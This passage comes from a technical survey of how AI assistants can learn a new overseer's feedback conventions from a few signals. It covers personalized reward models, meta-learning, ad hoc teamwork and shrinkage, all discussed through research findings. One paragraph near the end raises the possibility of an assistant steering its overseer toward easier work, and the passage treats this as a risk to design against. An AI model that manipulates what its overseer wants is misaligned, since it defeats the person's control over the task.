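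The separate query set guards against chance matches, such as one between the supervisor's praise and the first letter of the client's name. An outer loop that tested the model on the same ten reactions it had adapted to would score such a match as excellent adaptation. The letter would not predict her reactions to the other contracts in a separate query set, so the outer loop would move away from the starting point that led to the match. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) warns, for the same reason, that using the same data in both loops can produce a learning procedure that fails on new tasks.

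Splitting leaves each loop with less data. *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (2020) analyses a simple linear case and proves that using all the data in both loops works better when the assumed model is correct. Without that assumption, splitting still targets the best starting point, but reusing the data in general does not. No reward model describes a person exactly, so splitting is the safer choice for human feedback.

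An early application to preferences came from robotics. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of a simulated robot arm carrying out ten tasks, then adapted it to six new ones, such as closing a door. Whenever new comparisons came in, they reset the model to its meta-learned starting point and adapted it again to all the comparisons so far. Their method generally performed as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. PEBBLE, an earlier method, learns each task from scratch and needed up to 50,000 comparisons for some tasks.

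Those comparisons came from a formula, but Hejna and Sadigh also collected some from real people. They thought a person could reasonably answer at most a hundred questions. People often couldn't tell apart the clips for which the model's predictions were least certain, so the researchers let them skip those questions. In one task, the earlier experience slightly hindered learning because the pretrained model encouraged the robot to grasp the door handle first, when it could have slammed the door with its arm.

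The tasks in this work share structure, such as the way handles and drawers move, but that isn't evidence that a system can learn how people differ. Hejna and Sadigh leave users "with differing styles" to later research. Their outer loop also reuses the comparisons from the inner loop.

### Shared features and a few weights per person

Adapting every parameter of a language model to ten signals would invite overfitting. Many rater-specific reward models therefore share nearly everything between people and give each person only a short list of weights. The reward that person h assigns to answer y to question x is

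r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature of the answer that the model scores the same way for everyone, and each w is how much this person values it. Suppose the features are brevity, formality and technical detail. One summary is brief but neither formal nor detailed (1, 0, 0), and another is formal and detailed but long (0, 1, 1). A supervisor with weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 gives them rewards of 2 and −0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she picks the brief one 92% of the time. A colleague with weights of 0, 1 and 1 picks it 12% of the time.

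*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows how to learn both parts from ordinary comparisons, provided each comparison has an anonymous label for the person who made it. Nobody needs to name the features or explain their taste. For a new person, the method keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

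Barreto and colleagues also ask whether it is better to collect more judgements from each person or to recruit more people. Their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average error in training and its average error over the whole population is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

where m is the number of overseers, n is the number of judgements from each, and g = ln(2/δ). W is how much the error varies between one person's judgements, and B is how much people's average errors differ from each other.

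More judgements per person shrink only the W term, so with a fixed group of people the bound never reaches zero. Let δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01. A hundred people with a hundred judgements each give a bound of 0.043, and unlimited judgements from each would lower it only to 0.042. A thousand people with ten judgements each, the same total, give 0.011. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest with one judgement per person, but a meta-learner needs at least two, one to adapt to and one to test the result.

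The analysis shows that when everyone has the same preferences, a model with personal weights gains nothing and may need more data.

In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who chose between answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of questions with alternative answers. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Fitting personal weights to features from a pooled reward model did no better than not adapting, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between users. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of 2024, performed at chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

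The adapted model also scored up to 40 candidate answers to each question and picked one for the user. The simulated user preferred its pick to a pooled model's pick more often as the number of candidates grew. In a further test, existing reward models replaced the simulated users. These models had learned from real human judgements, but each represented the average of many people. The researchers removed the questions on which nearly all the reward models agreed. The personal weights matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

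Lee and colleagues use the same weighted sum, but they infer a probability distribution for the new user and derive the weights from it, which lets the model account for uncertainty about that user.

### Meta Reward Modeling

Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit a new person's weights afresh. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use MAML to find a good starting point for the weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), needs only two shared features, which they call base reward functions. It trains as follows:

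1. Draw a small batch of earlier users, two at a time in the main experiments.
2. Put 10% of each user's comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set.
3. Start every user from the same weights, and take one gradient step on the support set. Only the weights change.
4. Measure the error on each user's query set.
5. Give more weight to the users with the largest errors.
6. Use the weighted errors to improve both the starting weights and the shared base functions.

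Training can improve the average error by serving the majority and neglecting unusual people, so step 5 gives more weight to users with higher error. MRM multiplies each user's query error L by 1/(1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ)), where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of users from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight changes. A user at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5, one whose error is 0.5 higher gets 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 lower gets 0.27. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of users made the results worse, even for the people it was supposed to help.

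A large error can mean that someone has unusual taste or that they contradict themselves. MRM gives both kinds of people extra weight, though only the first kind has consistent preferences it can learn.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets of real people's choices. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and records which responses they preferred. After dropping everyone with fewer than six conversations, the researchers had 1,287 users with about six each. Reddit TLDR contains Reddit posts, each with two candidate summaries and an annotator's choice between them. It has only 40 annotators, but each made about 3,750 comparisons.

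The researchers trained on half of the people and kept the other half as new users. On PRISM, a new user supplied half of their conversations, typically about three, for adaptation. On Reddit TLDR, each new annotator supplied 50 comparisons, while the earlier annotators supplied 100 each in one version and 150 in another. The table gives the percentage of new users' remaining choices that each method predicted correctly:

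| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 per earlier annotator | Reddit TLDR, 150 per earlier annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe (shared features, no meta-learning) | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM, older underlying model | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer underlying model | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Most of the methods compared with MRM used the older underlying model, so the third row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the gain over a pooled model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit TLDR. Cai and colleagues also varied the number of examples from each new user. Every method improved with more examples, though LoRe improved noticeably only with a larger number, and MRM stayed ahead throughout.

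On PRISM, fitting people's weights without a meta-learned start gave 63.1% accuracy, which is worse than making no adjustment for the person. With the meta-learned start, the same kind of adjustment helped slightly. This is the best evidence in the study that experience with earlier people guards against overfitting to the next one. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-learn users lowered accuracy much less, by 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points among the worst-served tenth of new users. For that tenth, even the full method was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of them were probably in that group by chance, since it was selected for low scores.

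Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, reran MRM alongside other methods. On the two versions of Reddit TLDR, MRM scored 69.8% and 69.6% on new annotators, compared with 64.3% and 65.2% for their pooled model. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, each new user supplied 12 comparisons. MRM scored 77.2% there and the pooled model 78.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their own method reached 81.0% by also using a large set of answers that nobody had judged. It estimates which of these a given user would like or dislike, keeps the confident guesses, and trains on them as if the user had supplied them. Unjudged answers, and not only earlier overseers, can therefore help a model learn from a few judgements, although training on guesses could also amplify an early misreading of the person.

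### Putting past judgements in the prompt

With in-context learning, a language model can use a person's history without changing its parameters. The developer puts past comparisons in the prompt, marks which answer the person chose each time, and asks the model to judge the next pair. This takes little compute and works immediately for new users. A model trained on many people's histories could in principle learn to adapt the way MAML does.

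Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove a limit on this for a simplified transformer, the type of network used in language models. It averages the choices in the prompt and converts the average into a preference with a fixed linear rule learned from earlier people. But the average levels off as preferences get stronger. If we count a choice of the better answer as +1 and of the worse one as −1, the average is 0.46 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.91 for a difference of 3. A linear rule that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 will turn 0.91 into about 2, so the model underestimates the stronger preference however many choices it sees. A more complex network could learn a curved rule, so the proof doesn't show that in-context learning fails in general.

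The proposed remedy is to record how long people take, since they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model of decisions, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward difference, so a linear rule is enough. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small and old language model, on choices between foods by 42 participants. For participants held back from training, it predicted these shares of choices correctly:

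| Past choices in the prompt | Choices alone | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times seem to contain information that choices lack. But they also raise the problem of conventions, because a slow answer from the supervisor might reflect a close decision, careful reading or a phone call.

### The label-reversal test

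In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models that predict better after reading a user's history have adapted to that user. They trained small reward models to judge a new pair of answers after seeing four of a user's past comparisons. Then they swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the past comparisons without changing the answers' text. They kept only the cases in which the altered history implied the opposite choice on the new pair. A model that had learned from the user's choices should have changed its prediction every time, but on average only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

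The models did use the history. In one dataset, adding it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to nearly 100% for the other, but on new examples the same models were right only 53% and 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had been asked, instead of which answers the user preferred. An assistant that worked this way might notice that the new supervisor handles leases and write as it had for earlier lease lawyers. It would write in much the same way if she had rejected everything she praised. Telling the models to attend to the labels didn't help consistently. The share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% in one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% in another.

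The proposed remedy, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), writes the choices into a small part of the model's parameters, called fast weights because they change while the model is in use. For each past comparison, the model computes a list of numbers that summarises the chosen answer, k⁺, and another that summarises the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates the fast weights W:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

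Here v, which comes from the part of the model that computes the reward, points in the direction of higher scores, and η sets the size of the update. After the update, a new answer scores higher if its summary resembles those of the chosen answers and lower if it resembles those of the rejected ones. The fast-weight update is the inner loop of the same two-loop design, and the outer loop trains the rest of the model so that the updated model predicts separate comparisons well.

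Swapping every label reverses the sign of k⁺ − k⁻, so the history shifts the prediction by the same amount in the other direction. In the test, 78% of predictions changed. The model may also have used the labels in the other 22%. If an answer leads by 2 points without any history, and the history adds 1 point, swapping the labels cuts the lead from 3 points to 1 and the prediction stays the same.

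Accuracy improved as well. The figures below are for the smaller of the two models, which has half a billion parameters:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT beat the best alternative by 3.9 points on average across both models and all three datasets, and it ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the prompt. MRM usually came second, so both methods that change parameters for each user did well.

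Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, applied a similar check to a different kind of meta-learning. They kept a 30-billion-parameter language model fixed and used many users' data to improve a shared instruction for turning someone's history into a short profile. On 200 new users in each of two benchmarks, the improved instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from. They then repeated the training with every user paired with someone else's history. The score the training was meant to maximise barely changed, so that score can't have been rewarding adaptation to individuals.

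One of those benchmarks asks the model to predict the rating a user would give, which depends partly on how that user uses the scale. Putting the user's most relevant past ratings in the prompt worked best there, with an average error 0.175 points lower than the meta-learned profile. Byrne and colleagues point out that a short profile loses this kind of detail. Past examples in a prompt can evidently help a larger model with a rating convention, even though Wang and colleagues' small models hardly used the labels in their prompts. Reversing the labels is an easy way to check whether a given system uses them.

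### Simulated and real overseers

Much of the evidence for this view comes from overseers who don't exist:

| Benchmark | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|
| PRISM, Reddit TLDR, Chatbot Arena | Real people |
| Food choices | 42 real participants |
| UltraFeedback, as Barreto and colleagues use it | Simulated users who like or dislike 13 features, or existing reward models |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | Two or four simulated users, each of whom cares about one quality, such as honesty |
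| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a different weighting of ten reward models |
| HelpSteer2, as Xu and colleagues use it | Simulated users, each a different weighting of human quality ratings |
| Robot tasks | Mostly a formula, with a smaller test on real people |

Simulation lets researchers control how much people disagree, and the label-reversal test depends on knowing what each user would have chosen. But several of the simulated users choose by a weighted sum of features, which is the form that reward-feature models and MRM assume. Simulated users also don't get bored, change their minds or click the wrong button. Wang and colleagues measured MRM at about 20 points above a pooled model with simulated users on UF-P-2, while the like-for-like gain among real people on PRISM was 0.7 points.

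Some of the simulated tests also involve hardly any new overseers. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 use the same two or four users for training and testing, so the past comparisons only have to identify which of those users is choosing. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for them and the 100 earlier users combined. Their results show that P-TTT makes better use of a person's choices, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle someone unlike the users it was trained on.

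For real people, meta-learning from comparisons has so far brought modest gains on some datasets and none on others. Its use for conventions is less well tested, but MAML isn't restricted to comparisons. The inner loop could also adjust its estimates of a new supervisor's silence rates, starting from values that suit earlier supervisors. The system would still have to wait for whatever feedback she happened to give. Cai and colleagues propose that future models ask users questions, because one well-chosen question can resolve uncertainty that remains after many routine judgements.

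## Third view: treat the overseer as an unfamiliar teammate

The first two views treat the overseer mainly as a source of data, while the third also treats her as a teammate. The assistant at the law firm works with its supervisor. What it sends her affects what it learns about her, and she may adjust to it while it adjusts to her. On this view, a system should therefore approach a new overseer much as a footballer approaches strangers in a pick-up game, by quickly guessing how they play, joining in, and revising the guess as they play.

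Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged their field to build a single agent (a program or robot that acts on its own) that works well with teammates it has never met. Their example is a cyclist badly hurt in a fall in a park. Several passers-by want to help, but they don't know who has a phone or knows first aid, and some of them don't share a language. To compare two agents, the researchers propose drawing many teams at random, putting each agent in the same vacant place, and adding up the teams' scores. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, even if the other does better with one particular team.

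Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions that define the problem:

- No prior coordination: the agent and its teammates cannot train together or agree on roles and signals beforehand.
- No control over teammates: the agent can influence what they do, but it cannot change how they decide or communicate.
- A common objective: teammates may have extra goals of their own, but these do not conflict with the shared one.

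The first two describe a new overseer well. The third is harder to apply because the assistant also has to find out the overseer's objective.

### Recognising the type of partner

Stone and colleagues compare a good ad hoc teammate to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of partner and a method for recognising which class the current partner belongs to. The usual method is type inference:

1. Keep a library of types, each of which predicts how a certain kind of partner acts in any situation.
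2. Give each type a starting probability.
3. When the partner does something, multiply each type's probability by the chance that type gave to the action, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Choose the action that does best on average across the types, weighted by their probabilities.

I-SABL does something similar with pairs of silence rates, but a type can describe much more than two rates. Types can come from an expert, records of earlier partners, or simulation.

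Suppose the assistant's library has two types of supervisor. A coach comments freely and likes to be involved, while a proofreader mostly speaks up to correct something. They react to good summaries as follows:

| Signal after a good summary | Coach | Proofreader |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 60% | 10% |
| Silence | 30% | 70% |
| Complaint | 10% | 20% |

The assistant starts with equal probabilities and submits three summaries that it knows are good. The new supervisor says nothing about the first, which lowers the probability that she is a coach to 30%. After a second silence, the probability is 16%. Then she praises the third summary, and the probability rises to 52%, because a coach is six times as likely to give that praise as the other type of supervisor.

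The next contract is long, and the assistant has to decide what to show her before it finishes. A coach would improve a full draft with her comments, but a proofreader would find it an interruption. A short outline has smaller benefits and costs:

| What the assistant sends | Value with a coach | Value with a proofreader | Average at 52% coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 4 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Short outline | 3 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
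| Nothing until it finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outline is the best choice here, although it would be the wrong one if the assistant knew which type she was. It remains the best choice as long as the probability that she is a coach is between about 14% and 60%. Acting on the mixture thus lets a system hedge while it is unsure.

### PLASTIC

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) turns type inference into an algorithm called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation). One version, PLASTIC-Model, stores a model of how each earlier teammate behaves. It simulates many possible futures, draws a type for each simulation according to the current probabilities, and takes the action with the best average result. In the example, it would send the outline. Another version, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a ready-made way of playing with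 each earlier team and follows the one for the most probable team, so it would send the full draft. PLASTIC-Policy is cruder, but it works in tasks too complicated to simulate well.

A new partner rarely matches a stored type exactly, and Bayes' rule is unforgiving about this. If a type rules out something that the partner then does, its probability falls to zero and stays there, however well it predicted everything else. PLASTIC therefore limits how much a type can lose from one observation:

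loss = 1 − P(action given the type)

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Barrett and colleagues keep η at 0.5 or below, so one surprise can at most halve a type's weight before rescaling.

For example, suppose one type gives a 90% chance to each of a partner's first nine actions but rules out the tenth, while another always gives each of five possible actions a 20% chance. After ten actions, Bayes' rule would assign all the probability to the second type, while PLASTIC with η = 0.5 would assign 98% to the first. With the same update, one stray complaint from the supervisor would not eliminate an otherwise accurate description of her.

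This protection makes strong evidence count for less. After the supervisor's two silences and her praise, PLASTIC with η = 0.5 would give the coach a probability of 46% instead of 52%. PLASTIC also can't show that the new partner resembles nobody in its library. Its weights always add up to 1, so the least bad type can look probable.

Barrett and colleagues first tested PLASTIC-Model on a chase in which four predators on a 20-by-20 grid tried to surround a prey that moved at random. The algorithm controlled one predator. Computer science students had written the programs for the other three as a class assignment, without designing them to work with unfamiliar teammates. With four hand-written types in its library, none of them a student's program, PLASTIC-Model's team caught the prey 13.4 times in 500 steps. With a predator that copied its teammates' behaviour instead, the team caught it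 10.0 times. Types learned from 28 of the students' programs also worked well with the 29th, and types from one year's class worked with programs from another year's. PLASTIC-Model could therefore work well with roughly accurate types, although it did better when it knew its teammates' actual program.

The harder test was simulated robot soccer, which Barrett and Stone had also used in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*. The algorithm controlled one attacker, and its teammates came from seven teams, most of them entrants in the 2013 RoboCup competition. Barrett and colleagues compared PLASTIC-Policy with two alternatives. One was a single policy trained on games with all seven teams, which resembles a pooled reward model. The other tried the seven stored policies and kept track of which scored most often.

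In the smaller version of the game, with two attackers, the pooled policy scored in 38.2% of games. Trial and error needed about 1,750 games to reach that level and 10,000 to reach 41.8%. PLASTIC-Policy performed about as well as the correct policy within 25 games, and after five it ranked the right team as most probable 90% of the time. It was faster because it updated its probabilities after every action, based on how its teammates moved, while trial and error used only the result of each game. Similarly, an assistant could learn from an overseer's individual reactions long before the quality of her finished work shows whether it has understood her.

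This second test provides little evidence about how the algorithm would work with people unlike the earlier ones, since it had already learned a policy for each of the seven teams and only had to recognise them. In both tests, the teammates pursued a goal that the algorithm knew, and they did not learn from playing with it.

### Keeping the rules and relearning the convention

A library grows with every partner, and much of what it stores is the same each time. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) separate what depends on the task from what depends on the partner. They define a convention as one of several equally good solutions that partners happen to settle on. In basketball, for example, players have to dribble whoever their teammates are, but teammates can choose whether a raised hand means "pass".

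Their network has a task module, which all partners share, and a small partner module for each one. Each module gives a probability to every action, and the network multiplies the two and rescales:

π(a) ∝ g_task(a) × g_partner(a)

This formula doesn't make the task module learn only the rules, so training adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the task module's probabilities and the average of the best responses to all the partners. If every partner requires the same action, the task module gives it a probability of 100%. If half require one action and half another, it gives each 50%.

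In a simple game, two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they both pull lever 2 or both pull lever 4. After training with many partners, the task module assigns a probability of 50% to each of these two levers and zero to the others. With a new partner, the network keeps the task module, starts a fresh partner module, and continues to train both. It only has to learn which of the two good levers this partner prefers, and would have nothing to relearn if only one lever were good. Once the partner module assigns the four levers probabilities of 10%, 60%, 10% and 20%, the combined probabilities are 75% for lever 2 and 25% for lever 4.

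Shih and colleagues tested this on a larger lever game, a block-placing puzzle and a reduced version of the card game Hanabi. The network with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than a single policy for all partners, a network with separate modules but no penalty, and a simplified form of MAML. Most of the partners were programs, either written by hand or trained by playing with copies of themselves, but one lever test used choices recorded from people.

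For the assistant, the task module would hold what every supervisor wants from a summary, such as correct dates, and the partner module would hold what this supervisor means by silence. The assistant would then need the supervisor's few signals only to learn what silence means. But the networks could learn a partner's convention because they saw the score after each round. The assistant sees only the supervisor's reaction, which it can't interpret until it knows the convention.

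### What people carry from one partner to the next

People also seem to separate rules from conventions. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of volunteers play a lever game from separate rooms, where they could communicate only by seeing each other's choices afterwards. After five tries at three puzzles, each pair moved on to three new ones. When a new puzzle had two equally good levers, pairs matched much more often on the first try if they had already faced a choice between those same two levers, because they applied their earlier convention to the new task.

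Carrying a convention over to a different person is riskier. Shih and colleagues cite experiments by Robert Hawkins and others in which partners refer to objects more efficiently as they develop a shared shorthand, and they note that friends' private language can be incomprehensible to outsiders. A hierarchical account of conventions handles this by keeping beliefs about both what this partner means and what partners in general mean. One observation can then count fully toward the first belief and only partly toward the second.

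Suppose a supervisor writes "noted" beside summaries, and the assistant learns that she means approval. It considers two possibilities equally likely: everyone at the firm uses the word the same way, or each person is equally likely to mean approval or rejection. It should then give a 75% chance that the next supervisor also means approval. If she does, the chance for a third rises to 83%, and once five supervisors in total have meant approval, the chance for a sixth is 97%. If the second supervisor instead means rejection, that rules out a shared meaning, and the chance that a third means approval falls to 50%. In either case, the assistant's understanding of the first supervisor doesn't change.

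### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

A system could also try to rely on conventions as little as possible. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study agents that must cooperate with a stranger on the first attempt. Developers often train agents for cooperative games by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies can settle on arbitrary conventions that a stranger won't know. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the training partners.

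Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers. It scores 1 with a copy of itself but usually nothing with a separately trained agent, which has usually settled on a different lever. Two strangers who choose at random among the nine match a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. If both pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time.

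The argument rests on symmetry. Swapping the labels of two 1-point levers leaves the game unchanged, so nothing in the game can tell strangers which of them to choose. The tenth lever has no double. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, therefore looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In practice, each player sees a differently relabelled version of the game during training, so a convention that depends on the labels stops working.

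They tested this on the full version of Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Relabelling swaps the colours of the cards. The highest possible score is 25, and "extra task" in the table means that the agents also learned to predict which cards they could play:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with independently trained agents |
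|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical and don't predict the failures with strangers. One self-play agent hinted at a colour to tell the other player to discard their first card, but its new partner took the hint as a signal to play their second. When twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. However, other-play helps only with symmetries that the designer has listed, and some of the agents still developed private codes that worked even after the colours were changed.

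Silence from a new overseer is like a 1-point lever. Switching from a reward-focused habit to a punishment-focused one reverses the meaning of silence but doesn't change the meaning of praise or complaints. A system that relies only on explicit comments at first is making the other-play choice, but it learns more slowly, as Loftin and colleagues showed in simulations.

That loss matters more the longer the two work together. Suppose one player in the lever game always pulls the same 1-point lever, and the other copies it after seeing it once. They average 0.11 in the first round and score 1 in every later round. Two players who stick to the tenth lever score 0.9 every round, so the first pair's total score overtakes theirs in the ninth round. An overseer and a system can easily take the first pair's roles, since she has habits and the system can follow them. Avoiding her convention makes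 sense for the first few exchanges, but not over months of work together.

### Do current systems do this unprompted?

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether an agent needs a purpose-built library or partner module. Their agent played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using a plain recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could choose which of these two jobs its partner worked on, and it was rewarded only for soup.

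Agents trained with many different partners delivered more soup with new partners than agents trained with a single partner or agents without memory. The researchers could also estimate a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and the estimates improved as the game went on. The estimates were much less accurate when the agent had trained with the same variety of partners but had no control over their jobs. An agent apparently learns to represent its partner when the information helps it choose what to do. Training with varied overseers might therefore not be enough to teach an assistant their habits if nothing it does depends on those habits. However, the partners here differed in ability, and the experiment did not test whether the same holds for feedback conventions.

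Language models have far richer means of communication, but they can still fail to coordinate. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes, first alone and then with an identical copy. When paired, each copy saw only half of the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse together, including many that solved the mazes easily alone.

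In one failed attempt, the first copy gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the misunderstanding didn't show at first. The same symmetry defeats self-play agents, and it arose here even though the two copies had identical training. A stronger model, o3, avoided the problem by first describing exactly its coordinate system, its starting square and the information it needed. Across the models, pairs that did more of this groundwork got better results. The models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the reason for the failures doesn't depend on how well a model solves mazes.

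### Where an overseer differs from a teammate

Most ad hoc teamwork research assumes that the agent knows the goal and needs to learn only about its partner. The coach and proofreader example also assumed this, because the assistant knew that its three summaries were good. Suppose instead that the assistant thinks each summary has only a 50% chance of being good, and that a coach says nothing about 60% of bad summaries and a proofreader says nothing about 10%. Overall, a coach would then say nothing about 45% of summaries and a proofreader about 40%. One silence would now raise the probability that the overseer is a coach from 50% to 53%, whereas it lowered that probability to 30% when the assistant knew its work was good.

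*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the goal is known. Its agent keeps a probability for each combination of task and teammate, updates it by Bayes' rule from partial observations of the surroundings, and weighs the combinations by probability when choosing actions. It does this without ever seeing a reward. The method worked well in 70 problems across 11 kinds of task, which shows that type inference can cover targets and partners at once. But the right combination must be in the library, so the method needs a list of possible targets, as Grizou and colleagues' method does. With twenty targets and five conventions, the library would need a hundred combinations. The teammates in these problems also work on the task themselves, so their actions help to reveal it, whereas an overseer who only comments reveals less.

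PLASTIC assumes that teammates keep behaving the same way, but overseers also change. For example, someone who judges the assistant against its own recent level will praise it less as it improves. An assistant relying on a type it learned in the first week would then mistake the falling praise for a sign of a new kind of supervisor or of worse work. The designer can include such reactions in a type by making it depend on the assistant's recent performance, and Mirsky and colleagues describe methods that learn how a partner's strategy shifts from one interaction to the next.

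A system that can predict how its partner will react can also steer that partner. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, treat this as a useful skill. Their agent knows more about the environment than its teammate does, and steers the teammate towards the best joint result. An overseer differs from that teammate because she decides what counts as a good result. If the assistant nudged her towards work that is easier to produce, the two might cooperate smoothly while the assistant failed at the job she had set. A design borrowed from ad hoc teamwork should therefore let the assistant predict her reactions and ask her questions, but not reward it for changing what she wants.

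Unlike many ad hoc teammates, an assistant can ask in its first message whether silence means approval. Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent cannot communicate directly with its partners. One answer could settle what PLASTIC would have to infer from many reactions. The assistant should still compare the answer with what the overseer does, since a busy supervisor may promise to flag every error and then leave half the files unopened.

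## Fourth view: stay close to the average overseer

On the fourth view, a system should start by treating a new overseer as average and adjust to her feedback only gradually. Its advocates are less inclined than those of the other views to look for what is particular about her, because they suspect that much of what looks particular in ten reactions is chance, and that much of the rest is only her way of using the rating scale.

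Single reactions are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if each person had a fixed preference but reported it correctly only 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). At that error rate, an average of two of a new overseer's first ten choices would be wrong, and the system couldn't tell which ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people sometimes pick an answer when they have no preference.

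Annotators also use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied human reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations below another on recordings from the same batches. The stricter reviewer joined partway through, so the average score stayed flat from March to August 2026 even though the agent was improving.

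To correct for how each person uses the rating scale, a system needs only one or two numbers: how high her scores generally are, and how far apart she scores good and bad work. As with silence rates, it can start estimating these from a few signals.

### How far to move from the average

Suppose a new overseer's scores for ordinary work would, in the long run, average b points above everyone else's. The system doesn't know b. It sees d, the average gap in her scores so far, which equals b plus an error e due to moods, slips and the particular tasks she happened to see. Let τ² be the variance of b between overseers and V the variance of e, known as the sampling variance. If the system estimates b as ω × d, its error is

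ωd − b = ωe − (1 − ω)b

Since b and e are unrelated, the average squared error over many overseers is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

Trusting her scores too much makes the first term large, and trusting them too little makes the second large. The total is smallest where its derivative, 2ωV − 2(1 − ω)τ², equals zero, which gives

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it shrinks a person's apparent difference from the average. The less data the person has given, the more the difference shrinks.

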